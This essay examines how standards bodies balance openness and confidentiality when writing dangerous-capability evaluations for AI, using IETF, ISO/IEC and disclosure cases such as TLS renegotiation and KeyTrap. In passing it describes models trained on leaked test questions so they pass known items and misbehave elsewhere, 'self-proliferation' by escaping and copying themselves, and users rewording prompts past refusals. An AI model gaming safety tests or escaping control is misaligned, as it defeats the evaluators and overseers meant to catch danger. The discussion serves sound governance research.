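# Open and confidential participation in standards bodies for sensitive technical evaluations

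## What standards bodies do, and why some evaluations are sensitive

A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical rules, test methods or requirements. Engineers rely on these when they match a bolt to a nut, connect a phone to a network or measure the strength of steel. Many standards bodies earn trust by letting outsiders join the work, read the drafts and object. This openness is risky for some subjects. A public discussion of how to break a payment card can help thieves, and an exam doesn't properly test students who have already seen the questions. Tests of advanced AI systems can carry both risks, such as those that check whether a system could help someone mount a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

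### Standards, and how they come to bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Croatia's national standards body, HZN, publishes that wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Such a specification may set out test methods as well as a product's qualities.

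*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes a decentralised field in which industry consortia and national, regional and international bodies all write standards. ISO and IEC bring together national delegations with equal votes, and they run a joint subcommittee on AI. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, two of Europe's three official standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, also work through national representation, while the third, the telecoms institute ETSI, takes direct participants. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, is open to individuals.

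A voluntary standard can become binding when lawmakers refer to it. In the European Union, the Commission asks one of the three European standards organisations for a standard to support a law. The organisation drafts and adopts the standard, and the Commission checks it against the request. If the standard covers the law's requirements, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A product that follows the standard is then legally presumed to comply. A manufacturer may use another method, but it must show that the method meets the law's requirements. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the Standardization Regulation at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*.

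Purchasing and contracts can have much the same effect without legislation. A government department can make a standard a condition of a tender, and a hospital can write it into an agreement with a software supplier. The supplier can refuse, but it will lose the sale. In all these cases, the standard affects people who never attended a meeting, which is a good reason to give them a say while it is still a draft.

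*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists standard-setting first among three building blocks of AI regulation, followed by reporting to regulators and mechanisms for compliance. It recommends that many kinds of stakeholder take part in setting standards, and its proposed standards include risk assessments that draw on tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Four things that can be open or closed

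"Open" has several meanings in standards work, and a body can decide each of these separately:

- Participation is open when anyone affected may join the work and get a hearing, not only members or invited experts.
- Deliberation is open when the public can read drafts, arguments, objections and decisions while the work is going on.
- The document is open when anyone can read the finished standard, whether free or for a fee.
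- Test material is the actual questions, tasks, attack methods, answer keys and detailed results of an evaluation, as distinct from the method for running it. A body may publish the method and keep the material back.

Existing standards bodies are open in some ways and restricted in others. Most ISO and IEC standards are available only for a fee because, as Fort notes, royalties partly fund the two organisations. European law requires national bodies to let relevant parties comment on draft national standards, and European standards organisations to encourage small firms, consumer groups and environmental groups to take part. But when the Commission has requested a standard, only representatives of the national bodies may vote to adopt it, so a consumer group that helped discuss the text has no vote on it.

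The definition of a standard has changed on whether the document must be public. The definition that ISO (1976) used required a standard to be "available to the public" and to have the consensus or general approval of all interests affected. The later general definition drops the availability requirement, and WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of standards terms, keeps it only for international and national standards. On that reading, a document restricted to approved readers can still be a standard, though not a national or international one. This matters to any body considering a restricted annex, a part of a standard that only approved readers receive while the main rules are public.

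Wider participation also has drawbacks. Fort rates a small group of like-minded governments high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy, and gives a globally inclusive committee the opposite ratings. The tradeoff is familiar, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement and are not based on measurement.

### What a dangerous capability evaluation involves

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity to do it, and calls tests of that propensity "alignment evaluations". Its list of dangerous capabilities includes finding and exploiting software flaws, helping to build weapons, and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its local environment and operates copies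 of itself.

To see what a standards body would have to decide, suppose a committee is writing a test of whether a model gives useful help with hazardous laboratory work. For the trial run, it chooses a harmless substitute task in which volunteers must transfer a yeast culture from flask to flask without contaminating it.

The committee first has to decide what "useful" means. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the relative increase in an adversary's capability over what other public tools, such as an internet search, already make possible. So the committee needs two groups of volunteers, one with the internet alone and one with the internet and the model. It must also choose who the volunteers are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate results for different user groups,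 because a lone novice and an organised team gain different things from the same model. It also recommends separate measures of planning, troubleshooting and physical execution, because a model might write an excellent plan that a beginner lacks the manual skill to carry out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to work with or without AI models for eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers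 pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A reader who saw only the result "no significant difference" would not know that the data are consistent with the models giving no help or more than doubling success. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Outsiders can raise points like these only if they have the study's design, group sizes and main numbers.

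The invented committee could publish who counts as a novice, how long people work, how judges score them, and how large a gain counts as useful help. Its test material would be the exact tasks, the marking key, the prompts that got the best help from the model, and the notes on where each volunteer got stuck. Nobody could do much damage with any of this material if the test involves yeast. But the committee has reasons to withhold some of it once it replaces yeast with something dangerous, or wants to use the test on next year's models.

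### Four reasons for confidentiality

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious case is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. But a capable attacker may need only a general idea, or only to be told which of many published methods is the most potent, which saves a search. Shevlane and colleagues applied this concept to AI testing. A hostile group could train its own model on a set of dangerous test tasks, or reuse the techniques that evaluators found for drawing out a hidden ability. Even a result published without details can show that something is possible.

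Publication can also protect people. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, pointed out that public findings from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) help people hold developers to account but can also serve as a blueprint for attackers. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. A committee could prompt that inference by deleting every mention of a topic from its public text.

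Tests need protection from contamination whether they cover a dangerous subject, such as pathogens, or a harmless one, such as yeast. Developers train models on huge quantities of text, much of it from the web. If test questions are in that text, a model may do well because it has seen them before, and its score is then not evidence of anything else. Shevlane and colleagues described an accidental version, in which someone posts the questions online and they end up in the training data, and a deliberate one, which they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In a safety test, the likely result is a model that behaves well on the known questions and badly on others. Their remedy was to keep some evaluations private. Evaluators keep the questions in such a held-out test set from developers and the public so that nobody can train a model on them.

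Scores from a test before release can reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as what a company is about to sell, and Shevlane and colleagues worried that this would push them to rush. They suggested that developers tell each other only when a model passes certain high thresholds, and share more once it is on the market. Keeping secrets from the evaluators themselves does more harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access, information and time can make external tests less rigorous.

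Companies tend to combine commercial and safety reasons for withholding information. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites information hazards and commercially sensitive information in a single sentence as reasons for care, and the reviewers asked for redaction criteria fixed in advance. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats the two as separate constraints and proposes a procedure for judging claims of information hazard. This seems the better practice because a dangerous method stays dangerous after a product launches, when a commercial secret may lose its value, and because a company with an embarrassing result has an incentive to call it a hazard.

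Governments decide what information is classified, regardless of how risky a standards committee thinks it is. Officials may know which obstacles stopped past weapons programmes, and using this knowledge could make a test more realistic. But the developer may not be allowed to see that information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how developers can run sensitive evaluations without leaking classified data, and suggests guaranteed deletion of the data or tests on government hardware in secure facilities. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) proposed tiered disclosure, in which a reader's clearance or legal mandate determines how much detail they see. They also thought that a risk model's structure is often less sensitive than its exact numbers and more useful to share.

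For the laboratory test, the four reasons lead to different restrictions:

| Reason | What to withhold | From whom | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Dangerous tasks, answer keys, prompts that draw out harmful help, and some results | Potential attackers, and so the general public | Vetted experts, and the developer that has to fix the model |
| Contamination | Exact questions and answers, even harmless ones | Anyone who trains models, and any public website | Reviewers with no role in training; everyone, once the questions are out of use |
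| Trade secrets | Model details, release plans, precise scores before launch | Rival companies | Evaluators and regulators under a duty of confidence |
| Classified information | Whatever the government has classified, such as intelligence behind a task | Everyone without clearance, perhaps including most of the committee | Cleared people in approved facilities |

What the developer should have access to differs from row to row. It needs to know about a dangerous answer to prevent it, but it should not see the held-out questions that will test whether the fix worked. A single confidentiality agreement for all participants would give the developer the wrong access in at least one of these cases.

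### A small model of leaks and missed flaws

The number of people matters because the probability that at least one of them does something rises with the size of the group. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of doing it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Independence is an assumption, as are all the figures here.

If each participant has a 1% chance of leaking the test material and a 5% chance of spotting a given flaw in the test, a committee of 20 has an 18% chance of a leak and a 64% chance of finding the flaw. With 60 people, those chances rise to 45% and 95%, and with 200, to 87% and almost 100%. The small committee looks worse when there are many flaws. If there are ten, each equally hard to spot and independent of the others, 20 people find about six on average and have only about a 1% chance of finding all ten.

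The committee can avoid part of this tradeoff by letting 200 people read the method and only 20 see the test material. The chance of a leak would stay at 18%, and the 200 readers would almost certainly find a flaw in the method. The 20 would still have a 36% chance of missing a flaw in the questions, so this approach helps most when the serious mistakes are in the method.

The model leaves out a good deal, including screening and differences in expertise. Screening can lower the chance that a participant leaks. If it lowers that chance to 0.1% each, 200 screened people are no riskier than 20 unscreened ones. But open participation makes screening harder, and an attacker could join on purpose. A specialist with an even chance of seeing a flaw is as likely to find it as 13 to 14 of the model's ordinary reviewers combined, so a well-chosen small group may be more likely to find flaws than a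 large one.

Reviewers with the same training can share blind spots. If one flaw in five is a kind that nobody with the committee's training would notice, adding similar reviewers can't raise the share of flaws found above 80%, and outsiders from another field may help more than extra colleagues. Leaks can also have a common cause. If everyone stores the questions on the same badly protected server, a group of five may be hardly safer than a group of fifty.

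The model also doesn't compare the damage from a leak with the damage from a flawed standard. A leak is irreversible, while a committee can correct a flaw in the next edition. But according to Fort, ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, and a model that wrongly passed the test could be in wide use long before then.

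## How the Internet Engineering Task Force works in public, and where it keeps things private

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no formal membership. It publishes its standards free of charge as Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series that also includes reports and essays. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which engineers usually call RFC 2026, set out the main procedures. A draft revision with the same title (Salz and Bradner, 2026) keeps the basic method, in which participants debate each specification in open meetings or on public mailing lists and anyone can read the drafts.

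The IETF and the engineers around it do a few things in private. A confidential committee chooses the leaders, some workshops are by invitation, and people who find a dangerous flaw in a protocol often tell software makers before they tell the public.

### From draft to standard

Website owners use a small text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which pages to leave alone. Many owners also want to tell AI developers whether they may train models on their pages. The IETF is trying to standardise a vocabulary for this, so that "no AI training" means the same thing to every crawler.

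The process begins with an Internet-Draft, a public working document that anyone can post and that expires after six months unless someone updates it. According to Cooper (2026) in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, people post over 1,000 of these individual drafts a year, and none has any formal standing. The AI vocabulary began as a proposal from Open Future, a European policy organisation where Paul Keller works.

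A draft gains standing when a working group adopts it. A working group is a set of volunteers with a written charter and one or more chairs, and anyone can join by subscribing to its mailing list. By adopting a draft, the group commits to the general approach and takes control of the text. For example, the AI Preferences working group replaced Keller's draft with its own version, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, edited by Keller and Thomson (2025).

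When the chairs think a draft is ready, they issue a working group last call, which asks participants for any remaining objections. The AI Preferences chairs issued one for the vocabulary draft in September 2025, and the draft has not yet passed this stage. Needham (2025), in *Re: WG Last Call*, replied for the BBC on the closing day, and his message is in a public archive with everyone else's.

A successful draft goes next to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of engineers that manages the IETF's technical work. The steering group announces another last call, to the whole IETF. Under RFC 2026, this lasts at least two weeks for a working group's document and at least four weeks for a standard proposed outside a working group. Steering group members then review the text, and any one of them can enter a "Discuss", an objection that holds up the document until the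 authors resolve it. After approval, professional editors prepare the RFC for publication.

These steps can take months even for a short essay. On 7 October 2013, the steering group asked for comments on a document about consensus (IESG, *Last Call*, 2013), and it approved the document on 28 April 2014 (IESG, *Document Action*, 2014). The final checks ended on 23 June, according to the IETF's document history.

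A new standard starts as a "Proposed Standard". According to Salz and Bradner, it must be stable and have had significant community review, but it usually doesn't need working software behind it. It can become a full "Internet Standard" once engineers have used it widely and successfully. The IETF expects to learn from this use and correct its documents. This approach suits protocols better than safety tests, because a dangerous model might pass a flawed test before it is corrected.

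Anyone who thinks a working group ignored their objection or made a serious technical mistake can appeal. Under Bradner's rules, they go first to the chair, then to the steering-group member responsible for the subject, then to the whole steering group. If still dissatisfied, they can go to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee concerned with the internet's long-term design. The board can annul the steering group's decision but can't write a replacement. Appellants must file within two months of the decision becoming public and describe the facts in detail. Someone who never attended a meeting can find those facts in the public archive. A body that met in secret would have to give appellants another way to find out what happened.

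### Rough consensus

Under RFC 2418, Bradner's 1998 guide to IETF working groups, chairs look for "rough consensus" on standards instead of holding a vote. The dominant view should prevail, but repeating a view loudly doesn't make it dominant. As a rule of thumb, agreement from 51% of the group is too little and 99% is more than enough, and the chair judges anything in between.

Resnick (2014) argues in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not satisfied every objector. Chairs sometimes ask people in a room to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows roughly which way the room leans without a count, and the chair can then ask the people who hummed against to explain why.

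Suppose forty people support a login protocol that rejects any message more than five minutes old. One engineer objects that some cheap sensors lose track of the date whenever they restart, so the protocol would lock them out. If nobody answers the objection, the group doesn't have rough consensus, and forty more messages of support wouldn't change that. The group could answer by changing the protocol or by showing that these sensors never need to log in. Once it has given a good answer, the chair can go ahead even if the engineer still disagrees.

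This gives chairs considerable discretion, and not everyone in the IETF agreed that Resnick was describing existing practice. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a message on a public IETF list, criticised the draft for presenting fundamental changes to the practice as clarifications. The steering group (IESG) approved the document for information only, and according to its notice, no working group produced it. The document is an influential explanation of rough consensus, but it doesn't bind chairs. Resnick also complained that working groups were settling for ugly compromises, in which each faction got its favourite feature and people left in frustration.

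The AI vocabulary faced this kind of test at the September 2025 last call, when critics pointed out that AI is a technique and that publishers care about what it is used for. Search engines use AI at many stages, as do translation and accessibility tools, so a publisher who refused "AI use" might unintentionally disappear from search results. According to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the chairs had not expected objections this basic, and the group had to reconsider its approach.

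Slides for the IETF group's October 2025 meeting stated more bluntly that the last call had failed. The chairs had seen agreement after a meeting in Brussels that spring, but many people had joined since then, and the strength of the disagreement became clear only later. A closed group of the Brussels participants might have finished on time and published a vocabulary with this problem. Open participation also has drawbacks, since newcomers can reopen old questions and a company can profit from delay. Under rough consensus, the chair must judge an objection on its merits, whatever the objector's motive.

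Rough consensus depends on people being able to examine each other's reasons. A committee for a biology test might have five members who can see the questions and fifty who can't. If one of the five says that a question has the wrong answer key, the fifty can't tell whether the others have dealt with the objection properly, so they must either trust the five or stay out of the decision. The committee could still use rough consensus for the test's method, which everyone can read, and the five could use it among themselves for the questions. But a public call for objections to the whole test would miss problems that only the five could find.

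### Why contributions are public

At the start of a meeting, IETF chairs show participants the Note Well, a reminder that by taking part they accept the organisation's policies, including those on patents, conduct and the recording of meetings. A person who knows of a relevant patent that they or their employer control must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. Under these policies, a "contribution" can be a spoken remark in a session as well as an email or a draft. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) records the chairs of the AI Preferences group going through the notice.

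The rules also bar contributions that carry any requirement of confidentiality. RFC 2026 included this ban, and RFC 5378, the 2008 document on rights in contributions, kept it. If someone emails a working group and writes "confidential" at the top, the label has no effect. An IETF working group therefore couldn't put a restricted annex through its normal process. It could publish a standard for running an AI evaluation and leave another organisation to hold the questions, but taking part in the IETF would give no one a say over those questions.

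Working groups make or confirm their decisions on the mailing list because meetings move between countries, and many people can't afford to go or can't get a visa. Others find it hard to follow a fast argument in English, or want a day to check a calculation. RFC 2418 requires a group to review a meeting's decision on the list if people there haven't discussed the subject or had agreed on something different. The AI Preferences group held a two-day design meeting in July 2025 and planned to call for consensus on the list later, according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025).

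### Private decisions about people

Each year a nominating committee chooses new members for part of the steering group and the IAB. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from eligible volunteers. The organiser publishes the list of volunteers and announces in advance the method and the sources of random numbers, such as the results of named future lotteries. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to check the draw.

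The nominating committee's discussions are confidential. It publishes the names of willing candidates and invites comments on them, but keeps the comments private. An engineer might otherwise hesitate to call a well-known colleague disorganised, particularly if they work for the same company. Another body has to confirm the committee's choices, and the IAB confirms those for the steering group. Outsiders can check how the IETF picked the committee but not how well the committee weighed the candidates.

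The steering group publishes minutes of its formal calls and allows observers, but it can go into executive session for subjects such as appointments and legal advice. These exceptions do little harm to the openness of the standards because they mostly concern people and administration. Outsiders can still find the technical argument for a particular protocol feature on a mailing list.

### A private workshop that led to a public group

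The AI Preferences group grew out of a more restricted event, a workshop the IAB held in Washington on 19 and 20 September 2024 about how publishers could control the use of their work in AI. In its call for papers, the IAB limited attendance to invitees and asked applicants to submit position papers. Nobody would record or minute the discussion.

*Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) confirms that the workshop used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The IAB relaxed the rule for attendance, and the report names 42 participants. They came from AI companies such as OpenAI and Meta, publishers such as the BBC and the Financial Times, and civil society groups. The report withholds the identity of one government official at the official's request. Most of the position papers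 are also public.

The rule made it easier for rivals to speak frankly. A publisher could admit that its blocking didn't work, and an AI company could discuss how much training data it needed, without being named. One participant from an AI company thought there was plenty of text for training even if many sites opted out. Readers of the report can't tell which company, or whether it had a reason to play down the problem. Common Crawl, a foundation that distributes copies of web pages, sent people to the workshop and noted that the rule limited the details it could share afterwards.

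The workshop shaped the work that followed, although it couldn't adopt a standard. Its participants suggested a common vocabulary, ways of attaching preferences to web pages, and rules for combining several preferences. Krishnan and Nottingham, who chair the new AI Preferences group, described almost the same tasks when they introduced it. The group holds open meetings. The IETF proposed it in November 2024 and chartered it on 7 January 2025, according to the history on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. The IAB did not publish the final workshop report until May 2026.

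The invited participants also suggested leaving some subjects out at first, including enforcement and ways to audit whether AI companies obey a preference. Yet participants had named the lack of any way to monitor compliance as a main cause of distrust between publishers and AI companies. They may have had good reasons to start with easier tasks. Because of the Chatham House Rule, outsiders can read that participants broadly agreed on the exclusions but can't see who argued for them. The arrangement is tolerable because the public group can debate its scope again, and nobody has to accept a decision just because the workshop reached it.

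### The AI Preferences group in late 2026

The group first set an August 2025 deadline for both of its specifications, then moved it to August 2026. It was still arguing about definitions when that date came. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) cuts the vocabulary to two categories. "AI model training" means using a page, image or other file to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "Search" covers applications that mainly direct people to the original material, and it excludes summaries. According to a notice at the top of this August 2026 draft, the text doesn't reflect consensus in whole or in part.

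By early November, according to Cooper, the group had made progress on the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. It remained divided over a broader category covering the use of content when a model answers a question. The chairs had tried removing the most contentious terms. But Nottingham observed in the IETF's minutes of its 125th meeting (2026) that the group made progress when it met in person and very little in between. This is awkward for the IETF, which wants its decisions made on mailing lists.

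On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic posted an individual draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposing a simpler opt-out. It lets a site use ordinary robots.txt rules under a special name to refuse AI training by every participating company at once. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they planned to support it, and Anthropic had begun work on it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. The working group had not yet discussed the draft.

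Publishers disliked how the announcement was made. In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, accused the companies of using their combined influence to force through an unreviewed draft. Cooper, who was on the programme committee of the 2024 workshop, made the milder point that the draft has no official status but could become a standard in practice if enough websites use it. She also noted that it has no equivalent setting for search, although Google and Microsoft together hold almost the entire web search market.

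The public work still affected the result, because Kelley's draft borrows the group's definition of AI training. He also plans to propose his design as a change to one of the group's drafts. So the companies used the part of the public work that was close to agreement and bypassed the disputed parts. The IETF had no power to stop them, since its standards are voluntary and anyone can write software that follows a draft. A body writing AI evaluation standards could face the same problem if a few developers, who own the models and much of the testing equipment, agree on their own method while the public discussion continues.

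### Wiretapping

In 1999, IETF groups were designing protocols for telephone calls over the internet. Some countries required phone companies to make their networks easy for the police to tap, and participants asked whether the new protocols should include wiretapping functions. The IETF's leaders opened a public mailing list called Raven and took the question to a general meeting that November. In 2000, the IAB and the steering group announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804) that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards.

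The IETF gave several reasons for not designing wiretapping into its standards. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, and the internet crosses borders, so an international engineering body was the wrong place to design for one country's law. Extra functions would also make protocols more complicated, which tends to create more security flaws, and any access built for the police would have to be secured against criminals. The IETF took no moral position on whether governments should wiretap, and its leaders noted that existing network features already allowed much unencrypted traffic to be tapped.

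Something close to what they feared happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders activated the interception software in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The exchange software already contained most of a wiretapping system, so the intruders didn't have to build one from scratch.

RFC 2804 has another half that people quote less often. Its authors wanted anyone who did build a wiretapping mechanism to describe it openly, along with its known weaknesses, so that engineers could find flaws and check that it did no more than its makers claimed. Cisco did this in 2004, when it published its design for lawful interception as RFC 3924, an informational document that is not an IETF standard. The reasoning resembles the case against secret ciphers. (ETSI, the European telecoms institute, later went the other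 way on the first point and standardised a variant of internet encryption that lets network operators read traffic.)

An organisation can publish a description of something without endorsing it, which is useful for AI tests. A standards body could describe how a government tests models for weapons-related abilities, and criticise the method, without adopting it. But the argument for describing everything openly applies only partly to AI tests. When a weakness in a wiretapping system is published, its operators learn of it and can repair it. No similar repair is possible after a better way to grow a pathogen is published, and the information mainly helps people who want to grow one.

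### The TLS flaw of 2009

Security researchers often agree to an embargo, a period in which only the people who must fix a flaw know about it. An embargo covers information about a protocol, not the writing of the standard, so it can run alongside the IETF's public process, although the two conflicted in 2009.

The flaw was in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts connections to secure websites. TLS lets the two sides of an existing connection renegotiate, which means carrying out a new handshake to agree on keys and check identities. The protocol didn't firmly tie the new handshake to what came before it. An attacker who could intercept traffic could open a connection to a server, send the beginning of a request, and then pass off the victim's handshake as a renegotiation. The server would treat what the attacker and the victim sent as one message from one person.

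The attack was like writing "Pay £500 to the following account" at the top of a sheet of paper and tricking a bank's customer into signing the bottom. The attacker couldn't read the encrypted reply, so some engineers at first doubted that the flaw mattered much. Within days of the flaw's publication, a student showed how to use it to steal Twitter passwords by making the victim's computer post the victim's login details as a message.

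Marsh Ray, an engineer at the security company PhoneFactor, found the flaw in August 2009. He and his colleague Steve Dispensa took it to a confidential industry group, the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet. In late September they met with major software makers, and the participants began working on a fix under the name Project Mogul.

Martin Rex of the software company SAP wasn't in that group and wasn't bound by its agreement. He discovered the flaw independently while discussing a related question on the IETF's public TLS list, and described the attack there on 4 November. Ray and Dispensa then published their own account, and some software makers turned renegotiation off as a temporary measure.

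The permanent fix went through the IETF in public. When the two sides renegotiate, each now includes a value calculated from the previous handshake. An attacker's handshake and a victim's produce different values, so the server can detect the mismatch and close the connection. Eric Rescorla, Ray, Dispensa and Nasko Oskov published this as RFC 5746 in February 2010, about three months after Rex's message. They credited Ray with discovering the flaw first and Rex with finding it independently, and thanked people in both Project Mogul and the public working group for improving the solution.

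The private period helped, since the Mogul engineers already had a repair in mind when the news came out. But they had less time than they might have hoped for, and software makers had to rush out temporary measures. The repair also changed the protocol on both sides of a connection, so far more developers had to agree to it than a private group could include. A confidential group can prepare such a change, but it has to go public to put the change into general use.

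### KeyTrap

A later embargo, on a flaw called KeyTrap, held. The flaw was in DNSSEC, a set of standards that adds digital signatures to the system for looking up internet addresses. A server that checks these signatures uses a short number called a key tag to pick the right key. Different keys can have the same tag, and under the standards a server was to keep trying until it found a key and signature that matched.

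An attacker could exploit this by filling a single response with many keys that shared a tag and many invalid signatures. With 100 of each, a server might make 10,000 checks before giving up. Elias Heftrig, Haya Schulmann, Niklas Vogel and Michael Waidner, the German researchers who discovered the problem, found that one malicious response could stop a widely used server program from answering anyone else for up to 16 hours.

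The researchers told software makers about the flaw in early November 2023. Developers and large operators worked on patches together in private, then released them and disclosed the flaw on 13 February 2024. Most patches limited how many checks a server would make. This departed from a literal reading of the standards, but developers could do it without waiting for the IETF to change the text, and a patched server was safer at once even if other servers were unpatched. The TLS engineers could not make a permanent repair this way.

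The design behind KeyTrap dated from 1999 and had been in free, public documents for more than twenty years before anyone reported the danger. Many specialists had read those documents and written software from them. Open documents gave outsiders the chance to find the flaw, and some eventually did, but the small model of committee size in the previous section would have predicted a much earlier discovery. The readers may have shared a blind spot. If they were all trying to make the protocol work, few would have asked what would happen if someone sent a response designed to waste time.

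### When an AI finding doesn't fit an embargo

People who agree to an embargo expect that someone can fix the flaw. They need to know who can fix it, so that they can tell those people and few others. They also need an end date, or an event such as the release of a patch, after which publication will do more good than harm. KeyTrap met all these conditions. The TLS flaw met them less well, because so many people had to act and Rex worked out the flaw before the group was ready.

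Suppose evaluators find that a new AI model can guide a beginner through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The developer can train the model to refuse such questions or add a filter that blocks them. But a user may find wording that gets past the refusal, and the evaluators can't be sure that a second round of training has removed the ability. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't take those copies back.

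It is also unclear whom the evaluators should tell. Other companies' models may have the same ability or gain it within a few months. Public health agencies might want to prepare, and companies that make DNA to order might want to screen for certain sequences. Some of these organisations compete, and others are in rival countries. The KeyTrap researchers could write a reasonable list of the main developers of the affected software, but the evaluators' list would depend on how the danger might develop.

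The end date causes the most trouble. A software flaw loses much of its value to attackers once most people have installed the patch. Laboratory instructions, or a prompt that draws them out of a downloaded model, could be just as useful to an attacker five years later. Secrets are also harder to keep for that long. If there is a 5% chance each month that an outsider makes the same discovery, the secret has an 86% chance of lasting three months and about a 5% chance of lasting five years. The rate is invented, but Rex's message shows why it shouldn't be zero, and anyone with access to the model can run their own tests.

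Some AI findings suit an embargo. If a trick makes one company's online chatbot ignore its safety rules, the company can change the system on its own servers and the finder can publish afterwards. If a model discovers a flaw in a web browser during a cyber test, the evaluators can report it to the browser's maker in the usual way. A patch will fix that flaw, but the model will still be good at finding others. For findings about lasting abilities like this, evaluators could agree on a date to review the secrecy instead of a date to end it, and name someone outside the developer who must approve each extension.

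## Committees closed to the public, and what the law gives to open ones

Most standards bodies keep more from the public than the IETF does. At ISO and IEC, whose standards cover subjects from screw threads to AI, an outsider can't simply join a working group or read its discussions, and usually has to pay for the finished document. 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, publishes its members' technical arguments online, but only members can take part.

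Trade rules, US purchasing policy and antitrust law treat a standard differently depending on who was allowed to help write it. European courts have also ruled on who must be able to read standards.

### How ISO and IEC write a standard

Suppose a microbiologist in Nairobi hears that an ISO committee is writing the laboratory test described earlier, and she thinks the test's tasks are too easy. If the IETF were writing it, she could email the working group. But ISO's members are national standards bodies, so she would have to persuade Kenya's to appoint her as an expert or pass on her comments.

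ISO and IEC used to have partly separate rules, but ISO (2026) announced that a single rulebook for both would apply from 5 October 2026. That rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), lets a country join a committee as a participating member, which must vote on every formal question, or as an observer, which can read documents, comment and attend meetings. Participating members appoint experts to the working groups that write the drafts. These experts act in a personal capacity, so the microbiologist wouldn't have to defend an official Kenyan view. Only registered experts can take part in a working group, though its leader can invite a guest to one or two meetings.

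Non-profit organisations can apply to become "liaisons", and need the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. Some liaisons can send people to working groups, but no liaison can vote.

The working group's draft goes first to the committee's member countries, which have at least eight weeks to comment. Every national body then has 12 weeks to vote on a revised draft, and a final six-week vote usually follows. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. A vote against doesn't count unless the country gives technical reasons.

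Microsoft's Office file format failed this test in September 2007, when 53% of participating members voted for it and 26% of all votes were against. It passed the following spring, after changes, with 75% in favour and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, had joined the national committee just before it decided how to vote. The Swedish institute cancelled the result after finding that one company had voted twice. Under the "one country, one vote" rule, a company can't pack the international committee, but it can still try to pack a national one.

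ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether an objector represents an important part. If they decide the objector doesn't, they can record the objection and proceed. Under Resnick's account of rough consensus at the IETF, an objection needs a good answer even if only one engineer raises it. ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment they receive, but the microbiologist couldn't appeal if the response was poor. Only national bodies can appeal, within eight weeks, and an appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation.

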